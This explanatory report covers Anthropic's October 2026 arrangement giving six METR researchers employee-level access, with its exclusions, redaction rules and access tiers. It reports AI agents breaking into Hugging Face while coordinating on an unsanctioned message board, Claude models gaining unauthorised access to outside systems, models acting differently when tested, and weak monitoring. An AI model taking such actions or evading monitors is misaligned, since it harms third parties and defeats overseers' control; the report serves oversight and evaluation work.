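# What employee-level access gave METR researchers inside Anthropic in October 2026

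## Who are METR and Anthropic, and why did evaluators move inside the company?

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models, announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access close to what its own employees have. Six METR researchers took part. Outsiders had tested AI models for years, usually by sending tasks to a model over the internet shortly before its release, or by reading what the developer had written about it. The new arrangement differed by giving outside evaluators an ongoing place inside the company, with access to the people who train the models.

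### The company and the nonprofit

Anthropic is one of a handful of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it was founded on the idea that a company could build carefully, succeed commercially, and so encourage its rivals to adopt the same habits. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". Recruits who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the firms they turned down, and those firms become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this influence is strongest when Anthropic is ahead, and that Anthropic being ahead speeds up the whole field.

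Anthropic also has a lot of money at stake. In late September 2026, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relayed a Reuters account of Anthropic's leaked share-offering prospectus, in which the company laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

METR (pronounced "meter") is short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It began as ARC Evals, a team within another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. According to *Updates*, METR's list of posts, it took its current name in December 2023 as it became a separate organisation. METR says its purpose is to understand whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, running software and acting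 on the results. Most of METR's research has measured AI systems' ability at tasks ranging from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently it has also studied misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend, and whether anyone would detect and contain such behaviour. Donors fund nearly all of this work. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from them.

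### What a test from outside can miss

Evaluators test a model by giving it tasks or questions under controlled conditions and scoring what it does. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software. Safety evaluations measure conduct, or whether the model does the right thing when given a particular input. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. When Anthropic calls a model safer than the one before, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

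In June 2026, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what it could do (METR, 2026). METR used the model through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR could not set the bound without writing harder ones. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Its tests could not fully support that judgement, so it also relied on the trend across earlier models and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

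A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. METR (2026) raised this in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, and pointed to some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had not caught.

Harder and more realistic tests would ease both problems but do little about several other gaps. For example, developers can use a new model inside the company to write code and run experiments well before the public can use it, so a test timed to the public release may come late. METR had made this argument by January 2025, when it wrote that testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk.

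Training is another gap. A good score may mean that a model is well behaved, or that its training taught it to do well on that sort of test. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell which explains the results companies report on alignment benchmarks. Someone who can see how the developer trained the model has at least a chance of finding out.

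A developer's safeguards may also include software that watches its internal agents for misbehaviour, and an outsider who can only query the model cannot check whether that software works. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. The staff member needed access to the systems themselves, but only for this one defined task.

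METR has since set out, in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, what it thinks the public needs to know about AI development inside companies. The proposed work includes analysing a developer's internal incidents and asking whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how far AI is speeding up the developer's own research. An evaluator with only API access could do almost none of this work.

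Anthropic publishes its own answers to some of these questions. Its periodic Risk Report, which has a public version and a fuller internal one, sets out the company's argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. METR has reviewed several of these reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of August 2026 and called their review "relatively lightweight". A reviewer who sees only the report can test the company's reasoning, but will find it much harder to spot what the company left out or never noticed.

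Embedded evaluators are meant to fill these gaps. They work inside the company they assess but are employed by another organisation. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that, unlike external evaluators, they can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic adds that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

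### The incidents of summer 2026

These arguments were not new in 2026. What made them urgent was a run of incidents in which AI agents attacked real computer systems.

The largest involved OpenAI. In July, agents that the company was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises investigating what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents had used a shared message board that nobody had sanctioned to coordinate the attack, which lasted for days. The evidence for this was in OpenAI's records, so nobody could have established it by testing the finished model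 through an API.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gave a fuller account on 9 September. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models were running without the cyber safeguards used on released versions.

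Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what a model did, and identified three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material to share with METR. A scan of that set turned up a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further case of similar or worse severity. Although METR did not discover the fourth incident, preparing for an outside investigator led Anthropic to it, which is modest evidence that this kind of scrutiny is useful even before it starts.

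Separately, on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, in which the model had internet access by design. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and also to two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

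By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement would initially last eight weeks, and the two sides could agree to extend it.

METR appears not to have published the results by 5 December 2026. On that date its home page featured the Hugging Face investigation but no report on Anthropic's incidents. Its list of updates had no such report on 23 November either, but this is weaker evidence because the list also omits the Hugging Face investigation. Eight weeks from 9 September ended on 4 November. The next day METR published a large study of the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),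 but it covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not the incidents.

### The pledge, the Accord and the announcement

A few days after Anthropic disclosed the agreement, its chief executive made a broader promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly, he wrote, because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also thought it was a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe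 incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Amodei's plan had three steps, and embedded evaluators came first. Each frontier company would give an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. The later steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries and then coordination between governments worldwide. This order makes sense because rivals cannot see for themselves whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, and Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for making such promises verifiable. He also cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for anyone else.

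Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, responded favourably to the essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that the company proposing the rules was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection also has some force against embedded evaluation, as long as the company chooses its evaluators and sets their terms.

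Cotra had different doubts. She considered verification worthwhile for outside groups to do, but thought the science did not yet support the talk of "verifying" and "auditing". In her view, companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI were too high-level and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute cleanly. She wanted outside investigators to produce new evidence by forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for ways to test them, and publishing as much of the underlying data as possible. An auditor checking a list of commitments could perhaps manage with documents and a few interviews. The research Cotra describes requires much freer movement inside the company, so it is a better argument for employee-level access than auditing is.

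The White House took up a looser version of the idea. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start". According to Anthropic's summary, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which a company could do without letting them work inside it. The Accord made Anthropic's plan easier to defend politically, but the commitment to employee-level access came from Amodei's essay.

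Anthropic's announcement of 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), cites both the September pledge and the Accord and gives the company's reason for the arrangement. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. So it lets evaluators see far more than the public can and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. The stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a frontier company's systems and the company's own.

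The two grounds for secrecy deserve different treatment, because keeping dangerous technical detail from attackers protects the public, while keeping training information from competitors mainly protects Anthropic, even if it may also deny rivals a shortcut to more powerful models. Giving evaluators more information about the company also does not by itself leave everyone else better informed. Cotra had made a related point three weeks earlier, arguing that if evaluators investigated a company from the inside and reported only a high-level verdict, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the investigation had been any good.

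## What did the six researchers receive, and what was kept from them?

Anthropic gave the six METR researchers company hardware, space in its offices, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment teams. It also encouraged its staff to share information with them. 春夏冬's Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) describes these terms in the most detail and also covers the notes to Anthropic's announcement. The same four items appear more briefly in Сизов's Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) and 凤凰网's Chinese article *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). According to 凤凰网, Anthropic does not pay METR for the work.

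Anthropic has stated those four items. What each one lets an evaluator do must mostly be inferred from how METR worked before and from the subjects Anthropic's own risk teams write about.

### A laptop and a desk

The hardware matters mainly for the access it gives to internal systems. Many organisations let only approved devices connect to theirs, and METR does this for most of its own services. If Anthropic has a similar rule, which seems likely for a company guarding its models, an evaluator with a personal laptop could read whatever staff chose to send but could not open the systems it came from.

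METR's investigators had used company laptops before, when they looked into the Hugging Face attack and read thousands of logs, 凤凰网 reports. That access was for one investigation, while the six researchers have theirs for ongoing work.

A company laptop also has a drawback for an evaluator, because the company that manages it can usually record what its user opens. METR sends logs from most of its own platforms to a central system that checks for unauthorised access, and Anthropic probably does something similar. If so, Anthropic could probably see which records the six had searched for and guess what they suspected before they raised it. Nothing suggests that it has done this, and it has good security reasons to keep such logs. Barring the teams under assessment from viewing the evaluators' activity would solve most of the problem, but the press accounts mention no such rule.

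METR's earlier work shows why the office space was valuable. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, its non-public evidence consisted of existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. A reviewer who gets a vague written answer has to send another question and wait. In an interview, the reviewer can follow up at once, but only with the people chosen for interviews and only during the scheduled time.

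Someone with a desk in the building can ask what an answer meant, or ask a different person. They may also hear about a decision before it is made, such as whether staff should start using a new model. How much this helps the six depends largely on how often they are there and whom they sit near. Anthropic's description, as reported in the press, doesn't cover either.

### The tools and systems

Access to tools and systems is the most important of the four items and the vaguest. Anthropic defined it by comparison with its risk-assessment teams, and no press account lists the tools. The comparison dates from September, when Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* outlined a plan to give evaluators from several organisations "internal processes, systems, and data comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have". Under that plan, the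 evaluators would also monitor three sets of figures: how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. Checking such figures properly requires access to the underlying data.

"Employee-like" access here means access like that of Anthropic's risk staff, who may well see less than the engineers who train the models or the executives who decide when to release them. If the risk staff lack some piece of information, the six researchers probably lack it too, unless a colleague on another team tells them.

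Within that limit, the main advantage over a document request is that evaluators can look for things nobody thought to offer. A request works only if the evaluators can describe what they want and the company knows it has it. The company may not know, as when Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents missed the fourth one. If METR had relied on that search, it would have received an incomplete answer from a company acting in good faith. Evaluators with their own search access might also have missed the incident, but they would have been a second group searching, with different assumptions about where to look.

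*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a broader version of this case. It points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. One of its examples is whether a company's monitors cover everywhere it runs its models. Checking this means comparing a list of everywhere the models are running with a list of everywhere the monitors are running. A company could send both lists on request, but an evaluator with access to the underlying systems could try to build the first list independently, and might find a deployment the company had left out.

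Internal tools also let evaluators work with agents more like the ones Anthropic's staff use. What an agent can do depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model tools and information. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, discussed this at a conference on the day of Anthropic's announcement. She said that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, and that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss this. METR has had to build its own harnesses for much of its testing. Inside Anthropic, the six researchers can presumably run the company's, which would give them a better idea of what its agents can do there.

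Solaiman also warned that access does not guarantee a credible evaluation. Reviewers need expertise suited to the system, she said, and inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. The second point matters for embedded work because two evaluators who follow their own leads through a company's records may both do a good job and still produce findings that can't be compared.

### What Anthropic's own risk teams work from

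Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, shows roughly what access equal to the risk teams' would include. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings makes eight claims, supported by several kinds of evidence. Among them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment throughout their behaviour that Anthropic has not detected. The left column of the table below lists subjects the Risk Report covers, and the right column is inference about what someone with the same tools as its writers could examine.

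| Subject in the August Risk Report | What an evaluator could probably examine |
|---|---|
| The training processes behind the models | How Anthropic trained a model, and how its behaviour changed along the way |
| The alignment assessment | Full transcripts of the tests, including those that led to no published finding |
| Monitoring of models that staff use internally | What the monitors flagged, what they missed, and who followed up |
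| Sandboxing, which limits what a model can reach during training and tests | The actual settings, including whether a "sealed" test has an internet connection |
| The review before staff may use a new model | The evidence the reviewers had and any objections they raised |

The row on sandboxing is possibly the most useful. A document about the test environment in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents would presumably have described how the company intended it to work, but an evaluator who could check the settings had some chance of noticing the misconfiguration.

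There is also some evidence that seeing safeguards at work changes an evaluator's mind. The internal version of the August report contained examples of past worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. 春夏冬 recounts that after reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that the monitoring was weaker, and two routes by which a model might sabotage safety research were riskier, than the public information had led them to expect. Anthropic had selected and written up those examples. Someone who can open the monitoring records can pick their own, including dull ones, and so better estimate how often the monitors fail.

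An evaluator has to talk to staff to get some of the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher. Its models had by then reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer settle the question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic instead relied primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members. With a sample that small, an evaluator would want to know how Anthropic had picked the 16, how they understood the question, and whether other staff disagreed. Search access does not help much with any of this.

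### What staff may tell them

Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. The Japanese, Chinese and Ukrainian accounts all use a verb that means "encourage" or "recommend", so it is fairly certain that this is not an order. As far as anyone has reported, employees may decline to talk to METR, and the six cannot compel them.

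The encouragement is still quite valuable, because companies generally require staff to keep internal matters from outsiders, and people who are unsure what they may say tend to say little. Anthropic's September agreement had already allowed employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators, but only for an inquiry into particular incidents. The October wording extends that permission to work on alignment risk in general. Ordering employees to talk might not produce better conversations, since people who have to answer questions can answer only what they were asked and volunteer nothing.

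Staff probably couldn't treat the six quite as they treat colleagues. An alignment researcher might tell a colleague that a result looks wrong, or that a team skipped a test to meet a deadline, and expect the remark to stay inside the company, but METR's job is to publish. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares, and employees who own some could lose money if METR's findings alarmed investors. But an employee with a serious worry can now take it to somebody outside the company's management, with the company's approval, and that could matter more than how candid staff are on average.

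Outsiders cannot measure that candour directly. METR keeps the right to state publicly what level of access and information it actually received, according to 春夏冬, so it could report a general refusal to talk. METR described its November study as a "high-access" assessment, which suggests that there was no such refusal. METR would find it much harder to report that one important person had held something back, because the six researchers might not know.

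### Customer data, legal advice and architecture

Anthropic withholds information in a few categories that it defined in advance. The announcement gives three examples: customer data, material covered by attorney–client privilege, and information about the architecture of Anthropic's models. The full list may be longer.

The press accounts differ on what the three categories are for. 春夏冬 presents them as information that Anthropic does not share with the six, while Сизов and 凤凰网 present them as information that Anthropic can require METR to remove before publication. This matters because evaluators who have seen something can let it inform their conclusions even if they cannot publish it. The Japanese account is almost certainly right about architecture, because it also describes a note in which Anthropic explains why it withholds architecture and when it will make an exception. That note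 would make no sense if the six already had the information. The account is probably right about the other two categories as well. The two readings are compatible, since a company could use one list both to decide what to share and to remove before publication anything the evaluators came across by accident.

Excluding customer data is easy to justify, since people who use Claude have not agreed to let METR read their conversations. But the exclusion makes it harder to check Anthropic's argument in the August Risk Report that catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models is unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. The six researchers can check the claims about internal use against detailed records, but they have less evidence about customers' use.

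A separate Anthropic pilot gave METR a limited view of how customers use Claude. METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied this use with a tool designed to protect users' privacy. Anthropic published the aggregate data and carried out an additional privacy audit of everything it had shared. Aggregate data can show broad patterns of use, but it is a poor way to find a single conversation in which a model did something alarming, which is often what someone evaluating misalignment wants.

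Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. A company that shows such material to outsiders risks losing the protection, so Anthropic would have had trouble sharing it with the researchers even if it wanted to. The privilege normally doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the logs of an incident should remain available even when legal advice about it does not. But lawyers often run the internal investigation after a serious incident, and its frankest analysis may then be privileged. Nobody has reported that Anthropic uses privilege to keep risk information from METR, but the possibility is a reason for the six to collect their own evidence about an incident early instead of waiting for the company's account.

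Architecture is the most debatable of the three exclusions. It means the design of a model's network, such as how many layers it has and how information moves between them. Anthropic's note gives two reasons for excluding it. First, evaluators also work with other companies, so Anthropic has to allow for accidental leaks, and it considers architecture especially risky in that respect. Second, it thinks architecture is usually of little relevance to risk assessment. When architecture seems highly relevant, Anthropic plans to share the information after explicit internal approval.

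METR (2026) sorts the company data it handles into four categories, and the most sensitive includes information about architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. Anthropic has given embedded evaluators access to information about training and incidents but withheld information about architecture, so sensitivity alone cannot explain the decision. Its case depends largely on the claim that architecture is rarely relevant.

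The claim is plausible for most of the six researchers' work. An evaluator checking whether a monitor caught an agent tampering with a test doesn't need to know how many layers the agent's model has. But architecture probably matters for at least two kinds of question. One is whether developers can still monitor a model's reasoning. They often do this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but a new architecture might let a model do more of it internally, where no monitor could read it. An evaluator would want to know about such a change early.

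The other concerns AI research acceleration, meaning how much faster a company improves its models than it did in an earlier period and how much of the gain is due to AI. This was the subject of METR's first large study under the new arrangement. A better architecture is one way models improve, so somebody studying acceleration would want to know what had changed and whether people or AI systems had come up with it.

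The approval procedure is meant to cover such cases, but Anthropic decides what to approve, and the six may have to argue that information they have not seen is relevant. It would help them a great deal if staff could at least tell them, in general terms, that an important change had taken place. A published count of requests and refusals would show whether the exception works, while revealing little of what Anthropic keeps secret.

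The exclusion probably also covers the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour, because a full copy would reveal much of the architecture. Weights do not appear in the press accounts of the terms. Solaiman noted that reproducing a test may require access to weights. The six can presumably still run the models through Anthropic's tools, which is enough for most tests of behaviour.

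### The contract and the barrier inside METR

Anthropic limits the access to a small team working under an enforceable contract. A barrier separates the team's work from the rest of METR, including researchers working with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic also says the arrangement is not a way for other organisations to get information about the company, its customers or its partners.

The barrier is presumably there because METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google and Meta. A researcher who knew how Anthropic trained its latest model, and who then spent a month evaluating a competitor's, could accidentally give something away, perhaps just by asking a question that seemed oddly well informed.

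The barrier mainly harms the quality of the work. A METR researcher with a surprising result would ordinarily show the data to colleagues and ask them to find the mistake. On confidential points, each of the six can ask only the other five and Anthropic's own staff, who are the subject of the assessment. The barrier also makes it harder for METR to compare companies, which is one of the more useful things an organisation that evaluates several of them could offer.

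METR's publications about Anthropic also drew on different levels of access. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues came out on 20 October, five days after the announcement, but Anthropic had engaged them under earlier terms, without the new access. They expected different terms to govern future engagements. The acceleration study followed sixteen days later and drew on much deeper access. Readers who assume that every METR document from that autumn relied on employee-level access will give some of them too much weight.

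"Enforceable" leaves open who can enforce what. In September, before Anthropic had published any terms, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it at its discretion. A contract that obliged Anthropic to keep the access open for a fixed period could answer part of that objection. However, the Japanese account lists the contract among the measures that protect Anthropic's information, which suggests that its main purpose is to bind the six researchers to secrecy. If so, the objection stands. The six currently have access because Anthropic agreed to it, but EconoTimes reports that the company hopes to propose a form of government backing for such evaluators by 15 December 2026, and that the proposal would cover access among other things.

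The press accounts don't name the six, and neither does the announcement as the press has relayed it. METR's citation for the acceleration study credits the whole organisation, while its 20 October review lists three contributors. Anonymity makes it harder for outsiders to check whether any of the six has ties to Anthropic, but there is a reasonable argument for it. People with access to a frontier company's systems are attractive targets, and attackers had tried to phish METR's staff a few months earlier.

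### METR's own record with secrets

METR already had rules for handling other organisations' secrets before the October arrangement. As of February 2026, it sorted information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved could know about a non-public model, and they called it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". They used the codename even when both people in a conversation knew which model it was, and said "playful-panda lab" instead of naming the developer. Only researchers evaluating the model could generate or read its output.

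New METR staff have one-to-one training in which someone plays a curious outsider and asks them awkward questions. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes calendar entries that appear on the screens outside meeting rooms, using rooms with poor soundproofing, and betting on public prediction markets about matters on which staff may have inside knowledge. Another is telling someone that METR does not have access to a model, since a few such denials reveal which one it does have. These are real concerns for METR because, as Gyges points out, it says it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff.

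One of METR's rules is a slightly awkward fit for embedded evaluation. Outside official communication, staff must not use non-public information to comment on AI companies, and they must be able to support what they do say with public sources. The rule is a sensible protection against leaks, but it also means the six researchers can tell the public what they learned only through METR's formal reports, so the terms of publication matter more.

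METR had two technical security failures in 2026 that it described as near misses. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the software, which the researcher had used AI to write, silently disabled the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked an agent for its API key, the credential that lets software use a company's models. Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that this was the credits' commercial value and not a direct loss, because the developer had supplied them free. METR was slow to notice partly because the free credits left it with no bill to watch. It also had no way to cap spending on the key, and its staff were used to evaluations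 that consume enormous amounts of model output.

The May incident came closer to leaking the kind of data that companies worry about. METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly for access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to probe its public systems. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database through the public website where it displays transcripts of its tests. A bug would have let a skilled visitor read unpublished evaluation data, including some output from non-public models that should never have been in that database. METR took the service down when it first responded to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found the bug and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had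 discovered the bug or read anything private.

METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. To the best of its knowledge, neither incident affected the most sensitive category of data, which includes training processes and internal incidents. The May mistake still lends some support to Anthropic's concern about accidental leaks, because some sensitive output ended up in the wrong database even though METR had a sound rule about where it belonged. Anthropic's hardware probably reduces this danger, since records that stay on the company's machines cannot leak through METR's servers. It offers less protection once the six researchers start to move notes and draft findings into a report.

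## What could METR publish, and who decided what was removed?

Anthropic can make the six researchers remove certain kinds of information from a draft report, but it cannot stop them from publishing the rest. Anthropic announced that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to 春夏冬, whose account of the terms is the fullest, METR may publish its analysis of how much risk the company poses, what incidents have occurred and how the safeguards are working.

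### From a draft to a published report

Anthropic may require redactions only for information in a few categories defined in advance, such as passages that reproduce confidential intellectual property unaltered. The categories that Anthropic withholds from the six, such as customer data and legally privileged material, presumably count too. As far as anyone has reported, information that makes the company look bad is not a category, so Anthropic should have no right to remove a finding for that reason alone.

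If METR and Anthropic disagree about whether a passage belongs to one of the categories, Anthropic decides. If Anthropic decides that it does, METR has to remove the passage. METR may still say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified and what access and information it actually had, but it may not reveal what the passage contained.

Anthropic's final say weakens the protection that the categories give. A phrase like "confidential intellectual property" could cover many of the numbers in an AI company's records if the company read it broadly. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because they have seen examples of the categories but not the contract's definitions. METR can presumably read those definitions, so its public comment is the main check on how Anthropic interprets them. That comment works by embarrassing the company, and a company that thought a figure was worth billions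 to a competitor would probably accept some embarrassment to protect it.

There is still a reasonable case for letting Anthropic decide. If METR could overrule it, Anthropic would have a strong motive to keep the six researchers away from anything it was unwilling to see published, and they would learn less. A neutral arbitrator who could read the disputed passage might avoid this problem, but the reported terms don't include one.

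It is also unclear how much of METR's conclusions Anthropic can redact. 春夏冬 describes a power to remove information, whereas EconoTimes writes that Anthropic can require redactions of "certain sensitive findings". The difference often doesn't matter, because METR can delete a number and keep the conclusion it drew from it. But suppose METR concluded that a change in a model's architecture had made its reasoning harder to monitor. That conclusion would itself disclose something about the architecture, and Anthropic could plausibly require METR to remove it or make it vaguer. Readers would then depend on METR to tell them that a conclusion was missing.

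These are the rules as Anthropic presented them in October. METR published its November study under broader terms, which let Anthropic redact "any non-public information". METR disclosed this at the top of the study.

### The three access tiers

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three access tiers based on what they may see and publish. The table follows 春夏冬's summary of the tiers, except for SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, whose tier is inferred from the terms of its earlier work.

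| Tier | Information given | Publication terms | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever Anthropic decides is necessary for a narrowly defined investigation | The evaluator needs Anthropic's approval to publish | Probably SecureBio |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | The evaluator needs no approval. Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and the evaluator can say whether they were justified | No evaluator publicly named |
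| 3 | Close to what an employee has, including a view of training and of safeguards in operation | The same as in tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic gives up its veto over publication at tier 2, and tier 3 adds only access. METR's right to publish without approval therefore does not depend on its employee-level access. An evaluator in tier 2 would have the same right but would see much less.

SecureBio's work shows that an evaluator can have extensive access and still need permission to publish. In July 2026 it published a pilot review of the section on chemical and biological risks in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic gave SecureBio the unredacted report and 110 pages of supplementary material, then answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic also kept the right to veto or redact the review. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low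 but not negligible risk of enabling a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons, and that the risk for novel weapons was low but substantially uncertain.

That verdict may well be right, but the veto makes it less informative, because readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher one to be published. The case for secrecy is strongest in biology, since a careless review could teach somebody how to make a weapon. But redacting the hazardous details can usually address that danger, so it does not obviously justify a veto over the whole review.

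SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access when the review is finished.

Accenture, the consulting firm, has a broader assignment. It and Faculty, its specialist AI business, are to evaluate Anthropic's models, red-team them (attack them to find weaknesses), assess their alignment and check the company's safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's work, but not for METR's. Anthropic's announcement places every partner other than METR at an earlier stage, with less information and narrower publication rights, but 春夏冬's account of the announcement does not include Accenture's tier or what the firm may publish.

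Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access to assess the risks properly, and freedom to publish what they observe and conclude. Tier 1 evaluators lack that freedom by design. Anthropic presents the lower tiers as a starting point, and hopes eventually to have several evaluators in tier 3, each publishing its own analysis of the company's risks and important decisions. That would make the final say on redactions somewhat harder to abuse, because if two organisations had seen the same records and objected to the same redaction, Anthropic would struggle to blame the objection on one evaluator's poor judgement.

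### What METR asks for itself

On 14 October 2026, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its principles for this work in "Our approach to working with AI companies". METR aims to publish quickly and to disclose the scope of each assessment, any redactions and the limits of what it could establish. It does not claim to give assurance that a company's AI is safe.

The principles call for METR to have the right to disclose whether a company used its power to redact, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. This is more useful than METR's opinion on whether each redaction was fair, because readers can learn how much the missing information mattered to the report without learning what it was.

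METR had already assessed redactions that Anthropic made to its own reports, though not to METR's. In October 2025, METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of a risk report and found the redactions "justified on balance". In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed its redactions against four set criteria, including their scope. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of information it had redacted from the August Risk Report. METR can object to redactions in this way, but its objections are only recommendations.

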